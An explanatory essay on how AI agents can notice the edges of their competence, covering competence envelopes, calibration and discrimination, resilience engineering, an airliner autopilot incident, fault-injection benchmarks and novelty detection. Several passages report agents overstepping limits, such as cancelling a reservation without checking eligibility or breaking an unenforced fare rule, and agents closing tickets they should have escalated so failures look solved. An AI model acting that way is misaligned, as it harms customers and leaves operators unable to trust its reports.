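# How AI agents can recognize the limits of their competence and fail gracefully

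## Background: agents, envelopes and confidence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by taking actions, such as calling software tools or driving a car. Each agent handles some range of situations reliably, and sooner or later it will meet one outside that range. What happens then depends on whether the agent notices any sign of trouble, whether it carries on, asks or stops, and what condition it leaves the work in. Two bodies of research are relevant. Resilience engineering studies how hospitals, airlines and other organisations cope with events that nobody planned for, and machine learning research examines how well a model can estimate its chance of being wrong.

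There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's study of its own traffic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), uses a looser definition that covers any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The ability to act matters here because an agent that gets a departure time wrong can cancel the booking, whereas a chatbot can only give the wrong time.

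### A flight to cancel and rebook

Researchers at the company Sierra built *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of how agents handle customer requests, such as cancelling a Friday morning flight and booking a later one. *τ-bench* gives agents a mock airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, a written policy to follow, and a second language model playing the customer.

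*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) prints the airline policy in full, and its rules determine how hard the request is. On an ordinary economy ticket, the agent can swap the flights in one step. A basic economy ticket allows no swap, so the agent has to cancel the reservation and buy a new one. It may cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. Suppose this traveller bought a basic economy ticket last night.

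In the scheme of Barres and colleagues, an action is either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a request to run outside software. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), the model writes the name of a function and fills in its arguments, here something like "cancel reservation" plus the booking number. An observation is whatever comes back, such as data, an error message or the customer's reply. The trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations on the task. In the flight example, the agent might look up the reservation, find a basic economy ticket less than a day old, search for later flights and find three seats at 6 pm. It would then describe the plan, get a yes from the traveller, cancel the old ticket and book the new one.

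An action is irreversible if the agent cannot undo its effects with any later action. Looking up and searching change nothing. Booking changes the database, but under this policy the agent can still cancel the new ticket within 24 hours. Cancelling the old ticket is the irreversible step, because the airline can sell the seat to someone else a minute later. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a check that runs just before such steps and looks for, among other things, a cancellation that blocks a later flight change. An agent that cancels first and searches afterwards may find the later flights full and be unable to get the old seat back.

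Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. It also found that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. These figures are only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic's own model classified each call in isolation from the rest of its task, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. The share of irreversible calls can also understate risk, since a trajectory with a hundred harmless lookups and one disastrous cancellation would have a share of only about 1%.

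The final result can mislead in a similar way. Yao and colleagues grade an agent largely by comparing the database at the end with the one it should have produced, and they concede that an agent could skip the customer's confirmation and still pass. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues for measuring the entire trajectory instead. That seems right for studying limits, because an agent that cancelled without checking for another seat, then happened to find one, ends with the same database as an agent that checked first.

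### The competence envelope

The competence envelope of a system is the range of situations that it handles reliably. The idea comes from resilience engineering, a field that took shape at a symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004 and got its founding text when Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson published *Resilience Engineering* (2006). The book treats failure as a product of the same adjustments that let people cope with a complex world, whereas accidents are commonly blamed on a failed part or a person's error. Nobody has the time or resources to do everything perfectly, so people approximate, and this usually works. On a later web page, also titled *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel writes that things go wrong in the same way as they go right. If so, accidents alone are a poor sample, because near misses and ordinary shifts contain the same adjustments and are far more common. For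 example, an agent that cancels a booking before it searches for another will usually find a seat, and the log will record a success, but the same log also shows the habit that will one day strand a traveller.

Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that every system has an envelope, because resources are finite and surroundings vary. The boundary can be sharp or blurred, it can move, and the people responsible for a system tend to think it less brittle than it is. (Brittleness is a sudden collapse of performance at or past the boundary; its opposite, graceful extensibility, is the ability to stretch beyond it.)

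For language-model agents, Zhang and colleagues propose something close to an envelope, the region of tasks in which an agent performs consistently well. They place this region on a tree that runs from broad domains down to narrow ones such as ticket booking. An agent trained on Delta's website may or may not cope with Frontier's. Neither account specifies how well an agent must perform for a task to fall inside its envelope. Getting 80% of bookings right could put an agent inside its envelope or far outside it, depending on the standard, so an envelope means little without a success rate, which ought to depend on how serious a failure would be. A wide envelope doesn't guarantee reliability either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its envelope.

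An agent's envelope is different from what it is permitted to do, though the two are easy to confuse. In the airline test, the agent could move a basic economy passenger to another flight with one call, even though the written policy forbids it, because the software does not check the rule. Charges and refunds are part of the agent's job, but Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong amounts were the most common violation across all the models they tested. The policy's rule for transferring a customer to a human considers only permission. The agent should transfer the customer if the request falls outside the scope of its actions, and not otherwise. Read literally, this rule would prevent a transfer even when the agent is permitted to issue a refund but will probably get the amount wrong.

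Work on driverless cars adds the idea of an operational design domain, or ODD. The international standard *Road Vehicles* (2023) defines it as the conditions within which an automated driving system is "designed to function". These can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the traffic. The domain is unlimited only at level 5, the top of the industry's scale of automation. An ODD is a declaration, so it can misstate what the car can do, and a regulator need not accept it. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, treats a car's capabilities, its ODD and its operational authorisation as separate things that change at their own pace. Capabilities improve, the ODD changes over the vehicle's life, and NHTSA can widen or narrow the authorisation.

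In California, for example, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 that week, and similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. The cars were presumably no worse at construction zones on the 11th than on the 10th, when they were still allowed on freeways. Until the ban, their permission had been wider than their competence.

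Software agents have no agreed counterpart to the ODD. Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers claim generality for their agents at whatever level of detail they choose. A car can check whether it is raining or whether it is on a freeway, but even a good ODD cannot list every condition that might make the car fail.

### Noticing, deciding and what remains

Suppose the agent has cancelled the traveller's old ticket and then finds every later flight full. Three questions about it are worth keeping apart:

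- Has the agent noticed the edge? Noticing means only that something in the system registers the trouble and affects the next action. An error message that changes nothing does not count.
- What does it decide? It could search the next day's flights, ask the traveller, pass the case to a person or stop.
- What state does it leave behind? The traveller may end up with the old ticket, a new one, both or neither.

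An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. *MemComposer* (2026) includes the log of an agent that cancelled a reservation without verifying that the customer's reason was eligible. The agent didn't notice the problem, so it never considered asking or stopping. An agent that cancels a ticket, then sees that the other flights are full and stops at once, has noticed the problem and perhaps decided sensibly, but the traveller still has no ticket. An agent that books the new flight before cancelling the old one can miss the problem entirely and still leave the traveller with a seat.

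### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Many methods for noticing the limits of an agent's competence rely on confidence, an estimated probability that an answer, a step or a whole task is correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so about 80% of the tasks to which a well-calibrated agent gives 80% should succeed. Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones. A forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

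The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The meaning is simpler than the name. Pick at random one task that succeeded and one that failed; AUROC is the chance that the success has the higher confidence. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is a coin toss. Ties normally count as half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (successes × failures)

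(The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, which would put the 80% forecaster at 0 instead of 0.5.)

Imagine three assistants that each attempt 100 rebookings and get 80 right. They differ only in the confidence they report.

| Assistant | Reported confidence | Calibration gap | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% on every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
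| Graded | 90% on 80 tasks, of which 72 succeed; 40% on 20 tasks, of which 8 succeed | 0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Inflated | 95% on the 80 successes; 85% on the 20 failures | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

The calibration gap is the average absolute difference between reported confidence and actual success rate at each confidence level, weighted by the number of tasks at that level. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success is 1 and failure is 0. Lower is better for both. Graded's AUROC is calculated from 1,600 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 864 pairs, the two are tied in 672, and the failure has the higher confidence in 64.

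Suppose each assistant asks a person whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. A miss is a task that fails without the assistant having asked, and a false alarm is a question about a task that would have succeeded. With a threshold of 50%, Graded asks about 20 tasks, catching 12 of the 20 failures, missing the other 8 and raising 8 false alarms. Flat can only ask about every task or none, so it has either 80 false alarms or 20 misses. With a threshold of 90%, Inflated makes neither kind of error, even though the tasks it rates at 85% never succeed. Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms, and it makes sense to accept many more false alarms before a cancellation than before a search.

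Inflated is also easy to correct, since anyone who has collected enough outcomes can map its 85% to something near zero. Remapping can't help Flat, because its scores carry no information about individual tasks. Calibration still matters, because weighing the chance of a mistake against its consequences requires an accurate probability. But the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, ranks Graded ahead of Inflated, even though Inflated is the better guide to when to stop. Rabanser and colleagues use a version of the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, so their separate figures for calibration and discrimination are more useful here.

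Those figures cover 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The other 24 airline tasks had faulty answer keys or similar errors, and a wrong key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than their predecessors. On open-ended work, agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed but not at telling which attempts failed. The airline result deserves less weight because it rests on few tasks. The agents also rated their confidence only after finishing each task, which is too late to save the traveller's old ticket.

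## Brittleness, graceful degradation and graceful extensibility

Noticing trouble early helps only if the agent can cope with it. The later flights may be full, the search tool may be down, or the policy may have no rule for the traveller's case. Some systems lose a little performance in such conditions and others fail completely. Engineers often call the property that distinguishes the first kind "resilience", but they use the term in several senses.

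### Four meanings of resilience

Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, sorts the technical uses of "resilience" into four groups. Rebound is a return to normal after a disruption. For example, after a ten-minute crash of the reservation system, the booking agent picks up each conversation where it stopped. Robustness is the ability to absorb disruptions, usually ones that the designers foresaw, such as a search that times out. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise challenges the limits of the system. For example, if volcanic ash closes the airport and the policy has no rule about ferries, somebody has to find out whether the airline will pay for one. Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep stretching for years, as fares, software and owners change.

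Making an agent more robust does not always make it less brittle. An engineer might give the booking agent a second copy of the seat inventory to use whenever the main database is down. The agent can then keep working during outages, but if the copy is out of date, it can sell a seat that is no longer available. Woods uses "resilience" for the opposite of brittleness, and he adopted the term "graceful extensibility" because "resilience" had too many meanings.

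### The theory of graceful extensibility

In 2018 Woods built a theory on two assumptions: resources are always finite, and change never stops. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), a blog post about the theory, concedes that both sound banal and replies that designers often fail to take them into account. From the assumptions Woods derives ten "proto-theorems", which by his own account still need empirical testing. They concern units that adapt, and a unit can be a person, a team, a company or a piece of software. In plain words:

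| Group | Proto-theorems |
|---|---|
| Managing the risk of saturation | 1. Every unit can adapt only so far. 2. Events will fall outside that range and demand a response. 3. Each unit therefore needs a way to recognise that it is near its limit and to extend it. |
| Networks of units | 4. No unit can extend its range far enough alone, so units have to coordinate. 5. Neighbours can widen or narrow the range that a unit has left. 6. Pressure on a unit changes the trade-offs open to it. |
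| Outmaneuvering constraints | 7. A unit performs differently near saturation than far from it. 8. Each unit has a local position in the network, and no position is best. 9. Any single perspective is limited, and shifting between several reveals more. 10. Units tend to misjudge their own and others' capacity and have to keep correcting the estimate. |

The first group is the argument for keeping capacity in reserve. A lecture abstract from IEEE CSS, a society of control engineers, summarizes it as "viability requires extensibility". Every unit has finite resources, so it can handle only a limited range of events, called its envelope. Because the world changes, some event will eventually fall outside that envelope. If the unit is already using its full capacity, it has nothing left to respond with and its performance collapses. To avoid this, it needs spare capacity or a way to get more from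 its neighbours, and it has to notice that it is running short while there is still time to act.

The two assumptions are not enough to support this conclusion. A thermostat has finite resources and sits in a changing world, but it may well wear out before it meets a temperature it cannot handle. The argument also needs the premise that changes will exceed the unit's range within the period anyone cares about. That is plausible for an agent that serves thousands of strangers a day. Even then, the argument doesn't establish how much spare capacity is worth paying for. An agent that stops safely on the one request in 10,000 that it cannot handle may be good enough, and it will probably cost less than one that can extend its range.

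Woods calls the unused part of a unit's range its capacity for maneuver, and defines the risk of saturation by comparing that capacity with what current and upcoming demands will need. An agent with a limit of 30 tool calls per task has 12 left after 18 calls. If such tasks usually need 6 more at that stage, it has 6 to spare. If it has made 26 calls and still needs 6, it is 2 short, even though every call so far may have succeeded. It should have asked for help several calls earlier, particularly if asking takes a call or two. Fire commanders hold crews in reserve for a similar reason, because a crew requested only once the need is certain will arrive too late.

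### Plans and surprises

Graceful degradation is a planned, gradual loss of function. For example, an engineer might decide that if the payment tool fails, a booking agent will stop making sales but continue to answer questions and search for flights. The engineer can write down and test this behavior before deploying the agent.

Graceful extensibility applies to events that no plan covers. Permacomputing's *The Four Concepts Of Resilience*, a wiki page on Woods's scheme, groups graceful degradation with robustness because both only mitigate a breakdown. A system with graceful extensibility, by contrast, can grow from a surprise. Woods gives the example of emergency rooms, which adapt to changing patient loads and, after a mass casualty event, may have to find new resources and set new priorities.

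*Resilience is a verb* (Woods, 2018) describes adaptive capacity as including the ability to recognise when it is adequate to continue with the existing plan. An agent that improvised at every timeout would be hard to work with.

An agent can degrade gracefully by itself if its designers built in a plan for doing so and whatever triggers the plan still works. A capable agent can also extend what it does without help from a person, for example by writing a small program when a tool is missing or finding a route through another city. It is less clear that it can do so gracefully, because improvising takes it outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it.

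An agent also cannot grant itself more authority; permission to bend a rule has to come from someone entitled to bend it. If an agent helped a stranded traveller by breaking the airline's unenforced rule against moving basic economy passengers, it would be stretching in a sense, but at the airline's expense.

People can also contribute a second view of the problem. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, revives the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly for the world its model describes, but it cannot detect that the actual world is different. A person who sees the same case from outside sometimes can. Woods concludes that designers should build agents to work jointly with people during disruptions.

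That seems right for authority and outside perspective, but less obviously right for problem solving, where newer agents need people less than older ones did. The people an agent relies on can also run out of capacity, as happened with driverless taxis during the San Francisco blackout of 2025.

### Three ways to fail

Woods and Branlat's 2011 chapter *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* describes three patterns of failure and illustrates them with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management.

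Decompensation occurs when a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. Its responses are too slow or too few to keep up with events.

Working at cross-purposes means acting in ways that make sense locally but harm the whole. Two fire crews can do this by spraying a burning building from opposite sides, each driving the fire towards the other. Software agents could do something similar. If twenty booking agents each hold a seat for a customer who hasn't decided, the flight looks full even though nobody has bought a ticket.

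A system gets stuck in outdated behaviour when it keeps relying on what worked in the past after conditions have changed. Woods gives the example of the space shuttle Columbia. Before the shuttle was lost, NASA was under pressure to keep production going and discounted evidence that the system was operating well outside its boundaries. An AI agent could make a similar mistake, with lower stakes, by following a procedure it stored for last year's version of an airline's website.

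Woods recommends a different remedy for each pattern: anticipation to counter decompensation, synchronisation across roles to counter cross-purposes, and learning before a collapse to counter outdated behaviour. A manager who mistakes decompensation for poor coordination may choose the wrong remedy, calling more meetings and using up what little capacity is left.

### The autopilot of China Airlines Flight 006

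Decompensation is hard to see from outside, because a system that is compensating well produces normal results. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes an accident over the Pacific that shows how this can happen.

On February 19, 1985, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when the outer engine on its right wing lost power. This tends to make an aircraft turn and roll to the right. Pilots normally counter the turn with the rudder on the tail, but this autopilot did not use the rudder and controlled roll only with the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. As the aircraft slowed, these surfaces produced less force, so the autopilot had to move them further to get the same effect. According to a list of accidents by MITRE, a US research organisation, the autopilot tried to compensate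 until it reached its control limits.

Meanwhile, the crew were busy with the engine and the falling airspeed. At the aircraft's weight, its long-range cruising altitude on three engines was 37,000 feet, but another automatic system was holding it at 41,000. The captain ordered an engine restart at that altitude, although the maximum for a restart was 30,000 feet. When the speed fell through 240 knots, the captain switched off the altitude hold and used the autopilot to begin lowering the nose. The speed kept dropping, so the captain disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down faster by hand.

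The first officer had just looked up and seen a slight bank to the right. Without the autopilot's correction, the aircraft yawed and rolled further, entered cloud and fell out of control. Less than three minutes after the first officer asked air traffic control for a lower altitude, the crew reported being at 9,000 feet. They landed safely in San Francisco, with two people seriously injured and major damage to the aircraft.

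The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. A resilience engineer would put more weight on the fact that the aircraft's bank, which pilots routinely watch, stayed close to normal while the autopilot ran out of roll control. Both explanations are consistent with the facts, since a captain who had watched the instruments could have intervened earlier. But the second suggests a more dependable remedy than telling pilots to pay attention. An alarm that sounded when the autopilot had used, say, 80% of its roll control would have given the crew a reason to check the instruments.

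Woods also reports that Rayo and colleagues reanalysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents and found related problems. Some automated systems obscured the misbehaviour of others. Some compensated for it in ways that put the aircraft into unusual states that were even harder for crews to recover from. Difficulties in managing the automation could also lead to large, late transfers of control. Because the researchers studied only flights on which something had gone wrong, these cases cannot show how often silent compensation does harm, and it presumably works on most flights.

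### Performance against disturbance

Plotting a system's performance against the size of a disturbance gives a way to measure how gracefully it fails. A brittle system's curve stays high and then drops almost vertically, while the curve of a system that degrades gracefully slopes down gradually. Woods has borrowed a similar plot from materials science, where engineers compare the stress on a material with how far it stretches. Two useful measures from the curve are the largest disturbance at which performance is still acceptable and the steepest drop between neighbouring points.

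Retries provide a simple example, and they do for a software agent roughly what the autopilot did for the 747. Suppose a task takes five tool calls and each attempt at a call fails with probability *p*. An agent that allows itself three attempts fails at a call only if all three fail, which has probability *p*³. If attempts fail independently, then:

Chance of completing the task = (1 − *p*³)⁵

The average number of attempts per call is 1 + *p* + *p*², because the agent always makes one attempt, makes a second if the first fails, and makes a third if both fail.

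| Failure rate per attempt | Success without retries | Success with two retries | Average attempts per call, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 59.0% | 99.5% | 1.11 |
| 20% | 32.8% | 96.1% | 1.24 |
| 30% | 16.8% | 87.2% | 1.39 |
| 40% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 1.56 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 51.3% | 1.75 |
| 60% | 1.0% | 29.6% | 1.96 |

Retries are clearly worth having. If acceptable performance means completing 90% of tasks, the agent with retries can tolerate a failure rate of about 27%, compared with only 2% for the agent without them. The steepest drop in the table is also smaller, at 22 points with retries and 41 without.

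But an operator who watches only the success rate gets little warning. The agent's success rate falls by only 4 points as the failure rate goes from zero to 20%, but by 42 points between 40% and 60%. The number of attempts rises from the start and is already 24% above normal at a failure rate of 20%, so it is the better early signal, as effort would have been in the cockpit.

Assuming that attempts fail independently makes the agent look more reliable than it is. In an outage, three attempts in quick succession will probably all fail. If the cause is a rate limit, which rejects calls when too many arrive, retrying immediately can make the problem worse. Many agents doing this together would be working at cross-purposes, because each agent's retries could cause the others' calls to be rejected.

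If the vertical axis shows a pass-or-fail score, an agent that leaves the traveller with the old ticket and an explanation gets the same zero as an agent that leaves the traveller with no ticket at all. A measure of graceful degradation has to give the first agent partial credit. Counting successes can't determine how much, because that is a judgement about what the traveller loses.

### Fault injection in ReliabilityBench

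Engineers at Netflix routinely and deliberately caused failures in their own live systems to test whether the rest would keep working. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applied this idea, known as chaos engineering or fault injection, to language-model agents.

Gupta built mock services for scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with five tasks for each. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o attempted the tasks using two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step where the agent reflects on its failures and revises its approach. A program then checked the final state of the service, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed reservation on the right flight.

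The experiment varied two kinds of stress. Gupta worded the requests in three ways, from the original to versions with paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The software ran either without faults or with faults in about 17.5% of tool calls. Some faults produced an error message, such as a timeout or a rate limit. Others returned a plausible result that was incomplete, out of date or in a changed format. Gupta ran each combination twice, for a total of 480 runs per model, and used 320 further runs to compare types of fault.

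Rewording reduced the success rate of agents using Gemini from 96.9% of runs with the original wording to 88.1% with the most heavily altered wording. GPT-4o's results were within two percentage points of those figures. With both rewording and faults, Gemini's rate of succeeding twice in a row fell to about 84%.

Faults alone had a smaller effect. In the runs that compared types of fault, agents succeeded 79 times out of 80 with timeouts only, 78 with partial responses only, 77 with a mixture and 75 with rate limits only. Gupta concludes that rate limits have the largest impact. A plausible reason is that agents tended to abandon a task after a rate-limit error when they could have tried again. However, the best and worst conditions differ by only four runs.

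Of the results here, the recovery figures come closest to showing that retries hide agents' problems. When faults were introduced, ReAct agents met 47 explicit errors and recovered from 38, using 1.2 additional tool calls per fault. Reflexion agents recovered from 35 of 52, using 1.8. These extra calls do not affect the score because the program checks only the final state. If the two designs were equally good at recovering, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight, so the difference is weak evidence for Gupta's view that the simpler design recovers better.

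This is only the first half of decompensation. The experiment did not push any agent until its retries ran out, so it does not show whether a sudden collapse would follow. Other failures Gupta describes come closer to concealment. Agents sometimes closed support tickets they should have escalated, and a closed ticket looks like a solved problem to whoever manages the queue. Errors from changed data formats also spread through later tool calls.

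The results cover only two fault rates, so they can't show whether performance declines gradually or drops suddenly as faults increase. Gupta defined a heavier setting, with faults in 27.5% of calls, including suspended accounts and cascading failures, but did not run it. At the tested rate, performance probably changes little as faults increase. The retry formula above gives a 97% success rate at that rate of faults, though it doesn't account for faults that come without an error message.

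Gupta's broader conclusions go further than the data. Gupta says single-run scores overstate reliability by 20–40%, but the widest gap in the paper's breakdown by service is between 87.5% for single runs and 75% for two successes in a row. The experiment also used only twenty tasks and two models that are now several generations old. The method is more valuable than the numbers, and repeating it with current models at six or seven fault rates would be cheap, since Gupta's whole experiment cost less than $10.

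Fault injection will always measure robustness and degradation better than extensibility, because a fault that engineers have already listed cannot surprise them, although it may still surprise the agent. Keeping some types of fault secret from the agent's developers would help. Woods describes another use of fault injection at companies that run large digital services, where small failures let staff practise recognising anomalies, coordinating and choosing which functions to preserve, even though the next anomaly will probably be different. A comparable test of an agent would have to include the people it can call on. ReliabilityBench gives its support agents a tool for escalating tickets, but nobody receives the tickets they escalate.

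### Is the theory testable?

One of critics' two main complaints about this body of work is that it repeats earlier ideas. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2014 that resilience engineering largely repeats earlier safety science. Woods didn't publish the full theory until 2018, but the complaint also applies to some of it, because the advice to hold something in reserve and take small failures seriously is older than that.

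Graceful extensibility overlaps with antifragility, which the writer Nassim Taleb introduced in a 2012 book, but they are not the same. A reader commenting on Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) equates them. An antifragile system benefits from disorder, but a hospital that gets through a mass casualty event has shown graceful extensibility even if its staff are exhausted afterwards and it is no better than before.

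The theory could be unoriginal and still be right, so the more serious complaint is that it is too loose to test. It is hard to imagine evidence against the claim that every unit has limits. The same accident can also fit more than one of the failure patterns. Flight 006 is a standard case of decompensation, but it could also be described as outdated behaviour, since the captain kept relying on an autopilot that had always been adequate before. And if observers credit every system that survives with graceful extensibility and deny it to every system that collapses, the term does not explain why any of them survived or collapsed.

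It is best to measure capacity for maneuver before trouble starts. Woods cites mathematical and realistic demonstrations of this in flight-deck automation and in networks of digital services. The approach suits flight control because a control surface can move only so far, and a computer can calculate how much travel remains. An agent's remaining budget of time, money or tool calls can be calculated in the same way, but there is no obvious unit for how much unfamiliarity an agent can handle.

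One group of researchers tested the theory against the failure of the V250, also known as the Fyra, a high-speed train for the line between Amsterdam and Brussels. It entered service on December 9, 2012, several years late, and the operators withdrew the whole fleet on January 17, 2013, after ice caused one train to lose a base plate. The researchers broke the ten proto-theorems into 24 more specific patterns and found 21 of them in 176 coded items from reports, memos and videos, including material from a parliamentary inquiry.

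Many of the details do fit. The railway companies had bought the trains under a turnkey contract, which passed the risks to the manufacturer but left the buyers little opportunity to monitor design and construction. The manufacturer aimed to deliver trains, but the operators needed help with faults. The existing Benelux service stopped when the V250 started running, which was much the same mistake as cancelling the old plane ticket before securing a new one. Passengers had no established train to fall back on.

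Even so, 21 out of 24 is weak support. A single researcher did the coding, the team chose the case because it was a failure, and they had no successful train introduction to compare it with. Patterns as general as "all units have bounds" would probably turn up in any large project.

The three patterns that did not fully match are more informative, because they concern the parts of the theory that ought to be measurable. The people involved did not recognise capacity for maneuver as a quantity, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a way to measure it. They also did not assess risk by how much of that capacity remained. Finally, the case gave no evidence of a distinction between ordinary capacity and the extra capacity a unit needs near saturation.

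Software agents would allow a stricter test, because researchers can run the same agent thousands of times. They could take two agents that complete the same share of tasks, one of which needs far more retries, and expose both to a type of fault that neither has met. If Woods is right, the agent that needs more retries should usually collapse first, because it has less capacity for maneuver. If success rates predicted collapse just as well, researchers would have little reason to measure that capacity in agents.

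## Novelty: situations the agent was not built for

A situation is novel to an agent if it differs from those the agent was trained, tested or designed for. An agent that could detect novelty reliably would know to be careful before anything went wrong, but novelty is harder to measure than the number of tool calls remaining. Statisticians have studied outliers for decades, and since about 2016 many machine learning researchers have built novelty detectors for deep neural networks. Some of these detectors work well on benchmarks, but it isn't obvious that they detect the kind of novelty that matters.

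### New to what?

A situation can be new relative to the training data, to the designers' assumptions, or to what the agent can in fact do. These often come apart, as some invented requests to the booking agent show:

| Request | Training data | Designers' assumptions | Agent's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine rebooking with an airline founded last month | New | Foreseen | Probably easy |
| Routine rebooking, written in Welsh | Familiar | Not foreseen | Probably easy |
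| Refund on a partly used ticket | Familiar | Foreseen | Often gets the amount wrong |
| One booking for six people, three of whom want to cancel for different reasons | Familiar parts, new combination | Perhaps foreseen | Unknown |

Combinations like the last one are a serious problem for testing. If a request has ten relevant details and each can take five common values, there are nearly 10 million possible requests, while τ-bench has 50 airline tasks. Almost every real customer therefore brings a new combination of details, but most are still easy to serve.

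An input that comes from a different source than the training data is called "out-of-distribution", or OOD. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should instead look for wrong predictions, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to landing aircraft by camera, treats OOD detection as a rough proxy at best, since a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contains examples that the finished model gets wrong.

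*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) goes further and proposes judging the competence of the whole robot. An object that a car's camera system cannot identify is new to that system, but the car may still be fine if its radar detects the object and it brakes.

Operators care about whether an agent can handle a situation, but checking this directly requires knowing the right answer, and an agent that knew the answer wouldn't need a monitor. Software can at least try to measure how unfamiliar the situation is, as a substitute.

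### How detectors work

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors base this score on the model's output probabilities, distance in its internal representation, or an estimate of how likely the input is.

**Output probabilities.** An image classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The simplest detector treats a low top probability as a sign of novelty. If a classifier for cats and dogs gives logits of 6 and 1, the top probability is 99.3%. Logits of 1 and −4 give the same result, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. A variant called the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, distinguishes the two cases, with scores of 6.0 and 1.0. But as *CORE* (2026) notes, no method of this type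 can catch an unfamiliar input that happens to produce confident logits.

**Distance.** Before it reaches an answer, a network converts the input into a list of numbers, its internal representation. A detector can measure how far this lies from the representations of the training examples. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D²(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

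Here z is the representation of input x, μ_c is the average representation of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Dividing by the usual variation makes a large deviation count for less in a feature that varies a lot.

The covariance also lets the measure detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two features, say the length of a trip and the number of bags, each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A long trip with many bags, 1.5 standard deviations above average on both features, has a squared distance of 2.4. A long trip with few bags, 1.5 standard deviations above average on length and 1.5 below on bags, has a squared distance of 45, although neither value is unusual by itself.

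**Density and reconstruction.** A generative model can estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, and a detector can flag improbable inputs. Another method trains a network to compress and rebuild familiar inputs. If the network rebuilds a new input badly, that input is probably unlike its training data, but the network may also rebuild a very simple unfamiliar image well.

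All of this is harder with a language model. Its output probabilities are spread over tens of thousands of possible next words or word fragments, and "6 pm", "18:00" and "this evening" may all be right, so a low top probability can reflect a choice of wording. (Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, is one remedy.)

Measuring distance requires a reference set, but developers of the leading models do not publish their training data, which runs to trillions of words and is not divided into clear classes that could be averaged. A company could instead use its own agent's past tasks as the reference, much as Zhang and colleagues define an agent's ability to generalise by comparison with its fine-tuning data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning a language model on familiar data can improve OOD detection. But distance from past tasks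 measures what is new to the deployment, and a capable general model can handle many tasks that nobody has yet given it, so raising an alarm for each one would soon annoy people.

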